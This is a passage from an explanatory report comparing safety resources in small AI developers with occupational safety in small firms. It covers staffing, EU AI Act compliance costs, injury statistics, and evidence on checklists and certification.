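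Z.ai also reported having a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. An on-call rota, where people respond to alarms from home, needs fewer people, but a company of ten that promised the same cover would still have to use engineers who have other duties.

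No comparable figure is available for DeepSeek or for Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of open-weight models. Both received an F overall, and Mistral came last of the nine, but the graders had only public evidence on both companies, so the grades are a poor measure of their staffing. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, one of the best-funded AI companies in the world. Companies can therefore lack safety staff by choice as well as because they are small.

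Published safety test results are another indirect sign of developers' staff and resources. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. Only 31 models had their own published safety result, and only nine had one by the day of release. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

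Staff shortages cannot be the main reason, because the nine developers include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Some of the companies may have tested their models privately. But a small developer that builds on these models will often find no published safety results from the maker and will have to do more of the testing itself.

The leading companies also employ few safety staff for their size. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people across several companies. That is still enough people to put testers, advisers and auditors in different teams, which a ten-person company could not do even if half its staff worked on safety.

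### Governance roles by company size

Surveys on AI governance cover many more companies, but most of them use AI rather than develop models. In *The AI Committee of One*, the consultant Sneider (2026) reports figures from a survey that Gradient Flow and Pacific AI ran between February and May 2025. The survey's 316 respondents came from organisations that were assessing, introducing or using AI.

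| Company size | Has a dedicated AI governance role | Has a plan for responding to AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 500 staff) | 36% | 36% |
| Medium (501 to 5,000) | 62% | 62% |
| Large (more than 5,000) | 64% | 51% |

The 26-point gap between small and medium companies is too large to be easily explained by chance. If the three groups had about the same number of companies, each percentage would have a margin of error of roughly nine or ten points. Above 5,000 staff, size seems to make little difference to the governance role, and a smaller share of large companies than of medium ones has an incident plan.

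The percentages are less reliable than the gap between them. People who answer a survey on AI governance probably take more interest in it than most, so the true shares may be lower. The "small" group also includes companies of 400 people, and a dedicated role is surely rarer in companies of ten. The survey also doesn't show how independent the role is, because an AI governance officer who reports to the head of product would count the same as one who reports to the board.

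Companies without a dedicated AI governance role often add the work to someone's existing job. According to Sneider, 68% of privacy professionals in a survey of more than 1,600 people had taken on AI governance responsibilities. In companies of 200 to 500 staff, Sneider expects the work to fall to the head of IT, the chief lawyer, the head of operations or the finance chief. The head of operations is a riskier choice than the chief lawyer, who has little reason to favour a particular AI product, because the head of operations may be responsible for the process that the product is supposed to speed up.

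Sneider thinks this arrangement is right for companies of that size, provided the person gets six to ten hours a week and written limits on what they may decide alone. That person could approve a low-risk tool, such as a grammar checker, alone. An executive would have to approve any tool that handles clients' data, and at least two people would deal with any incident. Sneider sells this kind of advice, and the recommended hours are based on research about people who promote AI inside companies, not on measurements of safety.

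CSET likewise observes that published guidance on AI tends to assume abundant resources, and that employees of small and medium-sized firms will probably have to take on several responsibilities. It considers independent review boards infeasible for such firms, although outside partners can provide some independent review. It also sees advantages in being small, because managers can see most of what happens and respond quickly to complaints. CSET was writing about companies that adopt AI. In a small AI developer, the same closeness helps people notice problems, but the founder who sees most of the work has usually made most of the decisions about it too.

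### What developers do when they build on existing models

The best evidence on fine-tuners and application builders is *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, by Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025). They interviewed 18 people who build software on models that others trained, surveyed 86 more, and compared the developers' concerns with 874 cases from a public database of AI incidents. Five of the interviewees worked in small organisations and three on open-source projects.

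Most of these developers knew about the dangers and worried about the data behind a model, the model's behavior and misuse. But their safety work was often inadequate, especially in the early stages, when they prepared a project and chose a model. It also varied widely between developers.

Weakness at that stage is serious for a small developer because choosing a model is one of the few safety decisions an application builder fully controls. If the six-person pharmacy company starts from a model that often invents drug doses, its engineers may spend months building filters for errors they could have avoided by choosing a different model.

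The developers complained most about a lack of concrete guidance from policies and regulations. They also mentioned poor documentation of the models, gaps in their own knowledge, a lack of standard benchmarks and weak methods for monitoring. Sneider takes a somewhat different view, that companies know enough and mainly lack a regular routine. Both could be right about different people, since a manager who approves office software needs less technical knowledge than an engineer who must judge a model's weights.

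The sample has limits. Gao and colleagues interviewed 13 of the 667 users they wrote to on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and found the other five interviewees through their own contacts. The survey respondents came from a paid online panel, and almost half had only one or two years' experience with deep learning. Only five interviewees came from small organisations, which is too few to show whether small developers do worse than large ones.

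### The fixed cost of compliance

The main argument for exempting small firms is that some of the work a rule requires is the same whatever the firm's size. One practitioner roughly estimates that setting up compliance monitoring for high-risk AI often takes 300 to 500 hours. The estimate isn't broken down by task, but it is good enough to show how the burden changes with firm size.

Suppose that the work takes 400 hours and that a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year.

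| Staff | Working hours in a year | Share taken by 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,400 | 12% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 170,000 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 1,700,000 | 0.02% |

For the ten-person firm, the practitioner's full range of 300 to 500 hours is 1.8% to 2.9% of the staff's combined working time for the year. But if only one of the ten understands both the model and the rules, the set-up takes ten full weeks of that person's time, or 24% of their year. That person may well also be the one who trains the models.

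The table probably exaggerates the advantage of large firms, because they tend to have more products. If the thousand-person firm has ten AI systems and each needs its own set-up, the work takes 4,000 hours, or 0.24% of the firm's time. The small firm then spends ten times as large a share of its time on set-up, rather than a hundred times.

Sneider's figure of six to ten hours a week for maintaining the arrangement comes to 276 to 460 hours over a 46-week working year, nearly as much as setting it up again every year. This is at most 0.14% of working time at the companies of 200 to 500 people that Sneider has in mind, but it would be 1.6% to 2.7% at a company of ten.

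Some safety work takes less time at a small company. A product with fewer users usually has fewer flagged answers to read, so a company with few customers may finish in minutes what takes a whole team at a large company. Testing depends more on what the model can do. A two-person company that fine-tunes a model on virology papers needs as much expertise to test it as a large laboratory would, but has far fewer staff who might have that expertise.

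### Cost estimates for the EU AI Act

Published estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems differ widely. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. In a supporting study for the Commission, a team led by the Brussels think tank CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain.

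The table converts these sums into working time, at an assumed cost of €60 an hour, to make them easier to compare with the practitioner's estimate. The hours are only a common scale, because some of the money would go to consultants and certifiers.

| Estimate | Equivalent hours | Share of a ten-person firm's year |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner, first set-up | 300–500 | 1.8–2.9% |
| Commission, one system including verification | 150–240 | 0.9–1.4% |
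| CEPS study, new quality management system | 3,200–5,500 | 19–32% |
| CEPS study, yearly maintenance | 1,190 | 7% |

Much of the disagreement over cost is about what a company already has. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, argued in 2021 that a small or medium-sized firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. The €400,000 is about equal to the CEPS study's highest set-up figure plus one year's maintenance. Researchers from CEPS replied that their figures described a company starting from nothing, and that a company that already had a quality management system would pay much less. Medical device makers, for instance, already need one under other laws.

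The CEPS researchers were right to object to using this case for business in general, but it may be realistic for a young AI developer, since a start-up of ten people is unlikely to have a quality management system. The start-up's cost should still be lower than the 2021 figures suggest, because the amendments of July 2026 let smaller firms use a simpler system. The estimates also predate the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so they do not cover a small developer's cost of following the EU Code.

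Even a much cheaper system could cost more than the penalty for not having one. The micro-enterprise with €1 million in turnover faces a maximum fine of €30,000 for most breaches of the high-risk rules, and the CEPS study's lowest set-up figure is more than six times that. Companies still have other reasons to comply, since authorities can order them to withdraw an AI system and business customers may ask for proof of compliance.

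## How scarce time, money and knowledge affect safety in small firms

Small firms have a heavier burden of workplace injury than large ones. In *A Review of the Literature on Preventive Occupational Health and Safety Activities*, Hasle and Limborg (2006) concluded that small firms have difficulty controlling risks. Compliance costs are only part of the reason. Much also depends on how owners spend their time and what they conclude from years without an accident.

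### How safety loses out to urgent work

In a typical small firm, the owner is also the manager and handles sales, purchasing, accounts, production planning and staff. The firm may not survive if one of these goes wrong, so safety can seem peripheral, according to *OSH management in small and micro enterprises*, an article in OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA). Owners deal with urgent problems first and find it hard to put a money value on prevention. They also have little time to learn about hazards, so they often know little about them.

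In the joinery with eight workers, for example, an order may be due on Friday when the dust extractor needs a new filter. A late order could lose a customer, while another week of dust does no visible harm, so the owner puts off changing the filter. If this happens most weeks, the workers breathe in dust all year without the owner ever having decided to allow it.

An owner's values matter more in a small firm than a manager's would in a large company, as Kvorning and colleagues (2015) point out in *Motivational factors influencing small construction and auto repair enterprises*. Many owners see safety as part of a worker's craft, and therefore as mainly the worker's responsibility. In *Engagement of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises in occupational safety and health*, Hartley, Haslam and colleagues found a similar attitude in the United Kingdom through 149 structured interviews and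 nine short periods of observation inside firms. People relied on common sense and experience, and tended not to distinguish safety from the work itself.

That attitude works well for hazards that people learn about through experience. A roofer who regards a harness as part of roofing will wear one without being reminded. The attitude works badly for hazards with delayed effects, such as a solvent that causes illness after twenty years. Owners generally accept that noise is a problem, probably because everyone can hear it, but OSHwiki describes them as treating long-term exposures as hypothetical until an employee has symptoms.

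Even an accident may not persuade an owner to improve safety. Peter Hasle and colleagues reported in 2009 that owners of small firms attributed accidents to unforeseeable circumstances or bad luck. *Who should be responsible?* (2026) found that owners in Indonesia tended to shift responsibility for injuries onto their employees. Either explanation gives owners a reason to change nothing, because they see the accident as unpreventable or as the worker's responsibility to prevent.

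### What an owner can learn from a clean record

Serious accidents are rare in any one small firm, even where the risk is high. *The Transition from Occupational Safety and Health (OSH) Interventions to OSH Outcomes* (Micheli, Cagno and Calabrese, 2018) reviews earlier research that suggests this rarity leads owners to perceive less risk and changes their priorities. Only a very severe accident has a lasting effect on how they manage safety, and by then it can be too late.

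A clean record is weak evidence that a small firm is safe. Suppose an industry has one serious accident per 1,000 worker-years (a worker-year is one person working for one year). A firm of ten people would then average one serious accident per century. If accidents happen independently, the probability of having none is e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the accident rate and *n* is the number of worker-years. Over ten years, the firm accumulates 100 worker-years, so its probability of having no serious accidents is e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

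The table gives the probability of a clean decade for firms of different sizes, at the normal accident rate and at two higher ones.

| Staff | Normal rate (1 per 1,000 worker-years) | Twice as dangerous | Ten times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 100 | 37% | 14% | below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Suppose the owner of a ten-person firm thinks it equally likely that the workshop has a normal accident risk or twice that risk. After ten years without a serious accident, the probability that the risk is normal rises only from 50% to 52.5%. To rule out the doubled risk with 95% confidence, the firm would need about 1,500 worker-years without a serious accident. That would take 150 years, compared with 18 months for a firm of a thousand people.

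A regulator who oversees many firms can see the danger much more easily than an owner can. If a thousand ten-person firms all had the doubled rate, the regulator would expect about 20 serious accidents among them each year instead of 10, but about 980 of the owners would finish the year without one and could reasonably feel that they were doing well. Outsiders rarely tell them otherwise. Hasle and Limborg's 2011 editorial *Occupational health and safety in small enterprises* explains that reaching so many firms is expensive, so inspectors seldom visit them and advisory services show little interest.

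For an AI developer, the number of times people use the model matters more than the number of staff. The six-person company that serves pharmacists might answer 1,000 questions a day. If one answer in 100,000 were dangerously wrong, the company could expect such an error about every 100 days, far more often than the joinery has a serious accident. It would learn of the error only if a pharmacist noticed and reported it. A developer that publishes its weights may not see any of the uses. And if a harm is very rare, such as helping someone make a pathogen, a small developer can learn about as little from a few years without an incident as the joiner can.

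### Injury and death rates by firm size

Firms with fewer than 50 workers have about twice the fatal accident rate of larger ones, according to OSHwiki. The figure comes from a 2005 publication, so the ratio may have changed since.

Other statistics overstate the gap because they compare total injuries, and most people work in small and medium-sized firms. Micheli and colleagues report that these firms accounted for about 82% of occupational injuries and 90% of fatal accidents in the 15 older EU member states. In Italy they employ 79.4% of employees, and it is not unusual for them to have more than 90% of the reported injuries. If the share is exactly 90%, they have nine times as many injuries as large firms, but their injury rate per worker is only about 2.3 times as high.

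Part of the remaining difference comes from the kind of work small firms do. For example, roofing might have ten deaths per 100,000 workers and office work one, whatever the size of the firm. If half of small-firm employees but only a tenth of large-firm employees were roofers, and the rest worked in offices, small firms would have a death rate of 5.5 and large firms 1.9. Small firms would look almost three times as dangerous even though size had no effect. Large companies also hand some of their most dangerous tasks to small subcontractors, so accidents in that work count toward the small firms' rates.

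According to OSHwiki, the literature review for SESAME, EU-OSHA's 2014–2017 project on micro and small firms, found good evidence that serious and fatal injuries are proportionally more common in smaller firms. Industry has a strong influence on injury rates but does not seem to explain the whole difference. The data on less serious injuries are poor, and micro firms sometimes appear to do better than small ones.

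Under-reporting could explain that odd result. A death is hard to hide, but a small firm may never report a sprained wrist. Employees of small firms also feel more pressure to work when unwell, because one absence disrupts everyone's work. An injured person who stays at work does not appear in the figures for lost time.

Accident rates in smaller and larger firms are hard to compare. *Occupational Health Problems and Safety Conditions among Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Jahangiri, Azmon and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of workers from 711 firms in Shiraz, Iran, in which 60% of workers in firms with fewer than 25 staff had experienced an accident, compared with 52% in firms with 25 to 99. The paper attributes the difference partly to Iranian safety rules that apply only to firms with at least 25 workers. But workers in the smaller firms averaged 21.7 years' experience, compared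 with 14.2 in the larger ones, so if the question covered their whole careers, they had also had more years in which an accident could happen.

Noise, fumes, hearing trouble and breathing problems were all more common in the larger firms. That may be partly because staff there knew more about their own health, since 52% had had occupational medical examinations, compared with under 8% in the smaller firms. A firm that looks for problems can appear less healthy than one that does not, and an AI developer that publishes its test results can likewise appear less safe than one that keeps them private.

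### Risk assessment by firm size

Smaller workplaces in the EU are less likely to carry out regular risk assessments, according to EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises*. Across all sizes, 76% of workplaces carry them out. The findings come from the 2024 round of ESENER, the largest regular survey of how European workplaces manage safety, which covered 41,458 workplaces with at least five people in 30 countries. In the 2014 round, 30% of micro-enterprises did not carry out regular risk assessments, compared with 3% of enterprises with at least 250 employees (EUROGIP, 2016).

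EU-OSHA's *ESENER 2024 Quality report* (2025) compares workplaces of different sizes after adjusting for country, industry and other differences. It gives the results as odds, meaning the number of workplaces that assess risks for each one that does not. The last column of the table converts these odds to percentages, on the assumption that 70% of the smallest workplaces still assess their risks, as in 2014.

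| Staff | Odds compared with the smallest workplaces | Share that assess risks |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 1 | 70% |
| 10–49 | 1.38 times | 76% |
| 50–249 | 2.70 times | 86% |
| 250 or more | 3.77 times | 90% |

The gap is smaller here than in the 2014 figures, probably because the analysis also controls for whether a workplace has safety expertise and worker representatives. Large firms are more likely to have both, so controlling for them removes part of large firms' advantage.

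All of these answers are self-reported, and they don't show how good the assessments were. About 71% of workplaces reported regular assessments when the owner or managing director responded, compared with 88% when a manager with specific safety tasks did. EU-OSHA thinks this may reflect a real difference between firms, because those with such a manager may also take safety more seriously.

Of the workplaces that do not regularly assess risks, 80% said that they already knew the hazards and 78% that they had no major problems. The smallest workplaces were less likely than larger ones to say that the procedure was too burdensome. EU-OSHA acknowledges that they may have fewer hazards, but owners reassured by a clean safety record would also be likely to give these answers. Even so, 32% of all workplaces surveyed called lack of time or staff a major difficulty in dealing with safety.

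### What small firms ask for

*Felt and expressed needs regarding occupational health services* (Suraj, Horn and colleagues, 2026) reviews what small and medium-sized firms want from outside health and safety services. It covers 17 studies, most of them based on interviews, selected from 828 papers published between 2000 and 2024.

The firms in every study wanted information. They also wanted time, money, practical solutions that fit into the working day, less bureaucracy, and advisers they could trust. In one Canadian study, small businesses lacked the money to hire a qualified safety inspector. In another study, German managers said they could not find the time and attention to work through the process alongside their regular tasks.

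These are the needs that firms recognise, which may differ from what would protect their workers. In a survey of 724 German owners, only 30% wanted information about risk assessment. Owners who see no major problems are unlikely to ask for help finding them. Suraj and colleagues also left out studies that tested a programme, so their review cannot show whether giving firms what they ask for reduces injuries. More than half of the firms were in manufacturing and similar industries, and most of the studies came from Europe.

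Small firms also differ greatly in how they manage safety. The review includes a Canadian study in which Champoux and Brun interviewed 223 owner-managers and sorted their firms into four groups. About 59% belonged to the two groups the researchers called inactive, but 41% were active on safety and involved their employees. Being small evidently does not prevent a firm from managing safety, though these figures rely on owners' accounts of their own firms.

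### Which safety measures work in small firms

A safety measure that succeeds in one small firm can fail in another. Micheli and colleagues interviewed 40 owners and safety managers in Italy to find out why. They assume that a measure works by changing how people think or behave, and that whether it does so depends on the firm. For example, a new guard on a saw protects workers only if they leave it in place, and they may remove it if it slows them down and the owner pays by the piece.

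The Italian researchers divide each attempt into design, implementation and control, because different things go wrong at each stage. In a related study of 58 firms, knowledge seemed to matter most in design and money in implementation. A free guide may therefore help an owner choose the right ventilation system but not install it. Similarly, a small AI developer could learn what to measure from a published list of tests, but would still need computing power and several days of an engineer's time to run them. The firms said the most important aids were outside consultants, knowledge of what works, cooperation with associations and other companies, software tools and lower insurance premiums.

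Reviews of the research give only general advice. Hasle and Limborg concluded that simple, cheap solutions passed on through personal contact seemed to work best, but found too few studies of whether programmes were effective or practical. The Institute for Work & Health in Toronto then published a systematic review, MacEachen, Breslin and colleagues' *Effectiveness and implementation of health and safety in small enterprises* (2008). According to Suraj and colleagues, Breslin's group found that training combined with safety audits improved safety outcomes, but that few of the studies had evaluated their programmes adequately. The SESAME researchers later found some evidence for particular programmes, but little about whether they would work elsewhere.

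*Improving safety in small enterprises through an integrated safety management intervention* reports one of the few randomised trials, which assigned only 16 metalworking firms, each with 10 to 19 employees, to receive a programme or not. Coaches helped the owners and managers identify 48 safety tasks, and the firms had completed 85% of them by the follow-up. This suggests that owners will act when someone helps them see what needs doing, but it does not show that the tasks prevented injuries.

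A trial of that size could not show an effect on serious accidents. The 16 firms had between 160 and 304 employees in total. At a rate of one serious accident per 1,000 worker-years, they would together have about one every three to six years. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a programme that halved this rate, researchers would need roughly 45,000 worker-years in each of two groups, or about 4,500 ten-person firms per group for a year. Sönderstrup-Andersen, Carlsen and Kines likewise note that a single company often has far too few accidents to show whether a safety measure works. Researchers have therefore studied things they can observe more often, such as safe working practices and daily conversations about safety.

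Small AI developers have the same difficulty with rare, severe harms. They have to judge their safeguards against catastrophic misuse by indirect measures, such as how often testers get past them, because they cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out whether the safeguards work. These measures are only useful if the tests resemble what a real attacker would do.

### The advantages of being small

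Small firms have some advantages. OSHwiki notes that owners and employees often talk every day and can put simple solutions in place quickly. Employees tend to have more freedom and more varied tasks, which may be why they seem less exposed to stress and similar risks. *Leader-based workplace health interventions* (Hansen et al., 2016) cites research suggesting that employees of small firms often participate more in decisions than employees of large firms, and that an owner can have immediate control over working conditions.

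These advantages do not guarantee success. Hansen and colleagues tested a programme for leaders of small firms in Norway and Sweden, with mixed results. Several psychosocial working conditions and health outcomes worsened or showed no clear change, and one measure of job performance improved in the Norwegian comparison group as well. Much of the research on small firms also relies on what owners say. The SESAME researchers warned that employees' experience is often very different, so employees may disagree with an owner who describes the firm as a family.

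Short lines of communication help most after somebody has found a problem. They don't help with faults nobody has looked for, and a small team has fewer people to look. An owner with direct control can also order a release as quickly as a fix.

### Lack of resources, motivation or authority

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is a shortage of resources. Sinclair and Cunningham (2014) describe an earlier study by Sims in which managers' perceptions and other features of the organisation explained much of the difference in safety activity between businesses. Later studies pointed mainly to a lack of resources for anything other than production. Both probably contribute, and each can lead to the other. An owner with no time to look for dangers will not discover them, and so will see no reason to set aside time for safety.

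Some owners and safety staff also lack the authority to deal with hazards they know about and want to address, because somebody else makes the decision. *Negotiating safety practice in small construction companies* (2015) found that owners had limited influence on daily safety practice, which employees worked out on the job, particularly with customers. Micheli and colleagues add that many owners work alongside their employees and find it uncomfortable to give them orders. According to the SESAME review, small subcontractors often have little room to make their own decisions because they depend on a larger company.

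The remedy depends on what is missing.

| What is missing | Typical sign | Suitable remedy | Remedy likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | The owner knows about the hazard but keeps postponing the repair | Money, staff time or a cheap ready-made solution | A campaign about the importance of safety |
| Motivation | The owner sees no major problem | Inspection, customers' requirements or accident figures for the whole industry | A free guide that the owner will not open |
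| Authority | Someone wants to act but cannot decide | The power to stop work, or a duty on the customer who sets the terms | More training for the person who cannot decide |

The evidence for the remedies is weaker than for the causes. Small firms say that cheap or free help would make a difference, but few studies have measured its effect on injuries. Legal duties clearly motivate workplaces, since 87% of those in EU-OSHA's 2024 survey called them a major reason for dealing with safety. The share was lower in smaller workplaces, and OSHwiki reports that small and medium-sized firms respond more to their main customers than to legislation.

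EUROGIP's *OSH in micro and small enterprises in the EU* (2018) describes a study of 162 micro and small firms in nine EU countries, whose researchers recommended stronger state inspection. However, the share of EU workplaces that had received a visit from the labour inspectorate in the previous three years fell from 49% in 2014 to 40% in 2024. To address the lack of authority, researchers have proposed placing legal duties on the large companies at the head of supply chains, but the SESAME review found limited evidence of how effectively such approaches are used.

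The same distinction probably applies to small AI developers, although nobody has tested it there. Two people who fine-tune a model on virology papers may want to test it for dangerous knowledge but have no specialist to do so. Money or a shared testing service would help them. If they think testing is unnecessary because nobody has misused their earlier models, they need an outside requirement to test. An engineer who finds a dangerous fault on Friday but cannot delay Monday's release has enough knowledge and motivation, but needs the right to stop the release or direct access to someone who can.

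## When checklists control risk and when they only produce paperwork

Small firms ask for practical tools that take little time, and a checklist is an obvious choice. A good checklist lets people use an expert's knowledge without having to learn it first, while a bad one leads to paper compliance, where the firm completes the paperwork but its hazards stay the same. Research on food hygiene, safety certification and surgery gives some idea of what makes a checklist effective.

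### How a duty becomes a form

In the 1990s, UK food law gave caterers a general duty called hazard analysis. Owners had to identify every step in their business critical to food safety, put adequate procedures in place and keep them under review, but they did not have to write any of it down. Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, examined how about 80 small catering businesses in England and Wales dealt with this duty and with more specific hygiene rules. They interviewed the owners, read the local authorities' inspection records and assessed each kitchen themselves.

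A quarter of the businesses had never heard of hazard analysis. About another quarter had a written plan, but only half of those had ever reviewed it.

The businesses with plans had received help from an inspector or a consultant. Inspectors often helped by providing a checklist of points to include, and owners then regarded the plan as the inspector's responsibility because they had only followed instructions. More generally, owners took compliance to mean finishing whatever the inspector had specified at the last visit, whereas regulators meant a continuous process in which the business looks for its own faults.

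These findings suggest how a duty turns into paperwork, although Yapp and Fairman did not follow any single plan through every step:

1. The law sets a general duty, such as finding the hazards in a kitchen.
2. The owner does not understand it and asks the inspector what to do.
3. The inspector, who has many other businesses to visit, answers with a list.
4. The owner or a consultant turns the list into a template, with a box for each point.
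5. Staff fill in the boxes so that the inspector will find them complete.
6. Hazards without a box go unexamined.

Most of these steps are reasonable on their own, but the harm appears when the business changes. Suppose a takeaway's plan covers fridge temperatures, hand-washing and raw chicken, and the takeaway then starts selling sushi. The plan has no box for raw fish, so staff can fill it in correctly every day without anyone considering the new danger.

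A list also loses credibility if some items look pointless. An inspector told one pub owner to replace cracked floor tiles, and the owner objected that nobody prepared food on the floor. Yapp and Fairman found that owners in 83% of the businesses distrusted inspectors and the rules enough to deliberately ignore some requirements.

Even so, checklists got more done than the general duty did. Yapp and Fairman concluded that local authorities put hazard analysis into practice most effectively where they used prescriptive checklists. Many of these owners would realistically have had either a shallow plan or none. Owners who understood the reasons for the rules, for example from a seminar or an advisory visit, had carried out more of the requirements. They may have been more motivated to begin with, but the result suggests that checklists should come with an explanation.

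### Why inspectors and firms settle for documents

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", which is activity done in the name of safety, such as writing risk assessments and holding safety meetings, from the "safety of work", which is whether people actually avoid injury. They argue that people substitute evidence of safety work for evidence of safety because safety is so hard to measure. This substitution is especially tempting in a small firm, where even a decade without injuries provides little evidence about the risk.

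In a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (2020), Provan and Rae gave the example of a 26-page document on how to spray weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. Such a document protects a worker only if the worker reads it, behaves differently, and is safer as a result. If each of these happened half the time, one document in eight would protect a worker.

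Inspectors rely on documents because they cannot watch most of the work. A crew that repairs roadside water pipes, for example, moves around, and even its own company may have to phone the supervisor to find it, so the crew knows someone is coming before a visitor arrives. Documents are available at any time, so firms produce them for inspectors to see.

A firm that cannot convince its customers and regulators that it takes safety seriously may be unable to do business, so Rae and Provan do not conclude that firms should stop this work. Their argument is theoretical, so it does not show how much safety work is wasted.

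*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) draws on monthly interviews with 12 safety professionals over six months and more than 240 hours of on-the-job observation. The professionals often could not state an objective for their tasks, and the researchers noted an absence of work aimed at reducing risks to workers. The sample is small, and a firm of ten would rarely employ such a specialist, but the finding suggests that hiring one does not guarantee more than paper compliance.

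Documents can even increase risk. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) uses the term "enabling device" for a document that allows work to start, such as a safety plan that a contract requires before the first day on site. People who wrongly believe that the plan has dealt with the risks go ahead with work they might otherwise have questioned. This paper is also theoretical, but the same thing could happen at an AI developer. Suppose the six-person company that serves pharmacists allows a release only when the file contains a hazard review. An engineer in a hurry copies the review from the previous version, and the release goes ahead. Without the rule, a colleague might have asked whether anyone had looked for hazards.

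### Injuries at certified workplaces

If structured systems produced only paperwork, adopting them would not make workplaces safer. The best-studied system is OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing workplace safety, since replaced by ISO 45001. To be certified, a workplace must have certain processes and procedures, which an outside auditor checks, but it does not need a low injury rate.

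Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if injuries fell from ten to seven at a certified factory and from ten to nine at its match, the estimated effect of certification would be two fewer injuries. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

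They also found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. According to Bureau Veritas, a company that sells certification, each additional injury or illness was associated with a 21% lower probability that a workplace would adopt the standard in the next two years. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would therefore exaggerate the benefit. The study's method removes differences that stay constant over time, but it cannot fully remove the effect of other changes that coincide with certification, such as when a new manager applies for the certificate and also replaces the old machines.

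A Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), did not find the same benefit. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified system with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The researchers could not tell whether safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification or whether workplaces had improved while preparing for the audit.

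The Danish result for severe accidents is imprecise. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 12%, so if the two are independent, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 18% after certification to a rise of about 18%. But Dyreborg and colleagues also examined all reportable accidents, which is closer to what the American study counted, and again found no fall three years after certification. Danish law may already require much of what the standard does, which would leave less for certification to add and could explain why the two studies' results differ.

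Another Danish study, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2022), examined whether certified workplaces do more to prevent harm or only have better procedures. The researchers compared survey answers from 630 certified workplaces and 1,917 others. They gave each workplace separate scores for process, such as risk assessments and management reviews, and for content, meaning practical measures such as reducing noise or replacing ladders with scaffolding.

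The certified workplaces scored higher than the uncertified ones on both process and content, so paper compliance was not the general pattern. But a small group of them scored high on process and low on content, the pattern paper compliance would produce in a survey. Another small group made considerably less effort than the uncertified workplaces, even though everyone in it had passed an audit. Certified workplaces in Denmark were exempt from labour inspectorate visits and received a smiley face on the inspectorate's website, so a firm could want the certificate for reasons unrelated to safety. The scores are self-reported, and the study included only workplaces with a safety committee, which Danish law requires for workplaces with 35 or more employees.

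OiRA (Online interactive Risk Assessment), a free tool from EU-OSHA, is designed for much smaller firms. The owner of a hair salon goes through a list of hazards written for hairdressers, judges which ones need attention, and receives a plan of action. This solves part of the caterers' problem, because the owner does not have to work out the hazards from nothing. But the tool depends on what the owner enters. An owner can report that the ventilation is good without measuring anything, and can fail to act on the plan. The number of completed assessments therefore measures safety work. To learn whether the tool makes salons safer, researchers would have to compare injuries, or at least the level of chemicals in the air, between salons that used it and similar salons that did not.

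### The surgical checklist

The most famous evidence for checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization (WHO) designed a 19-item checklist that a surgical team goes through together to prevent errors such as operating on the wrong patient or leaving a swab inside. According to *Surgical checklists*, an article on how staff use them, the original evaluation found that deaths in major surgery fell by 47% and complications by 36%. A study of emergency surgery found that deaths fell by 62%.

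In Ontario, by contrast, introducing checklists brought no significant reduction in deaths or complications, according to *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a hospital in Chile. In the largest of the 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, Urbach's team in Canada compared 109,341 patients before the checklist with 106,360 after it. If 1% of the patients had died before the checklist, a 47% fall would have cut deaths from about 1,090 in the first group to about 560 in the second, a difference far too large to miss. A fall of less than about a tenth could have gone undetected.

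Other hospitals had results in between. The 500-bed Chilean hospital found almost 30% lower odds of death after it introduced the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study of orthopaedic patients in which deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6% and an American study in which they rose from 0.9% to 1.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the British study, with only 965 patients, was too small to reveal much about deaths. At the American hospital, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections after several other kinds of surgery hardly changed or rose.

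Several differences could explain these results, and the studies do not separate them:

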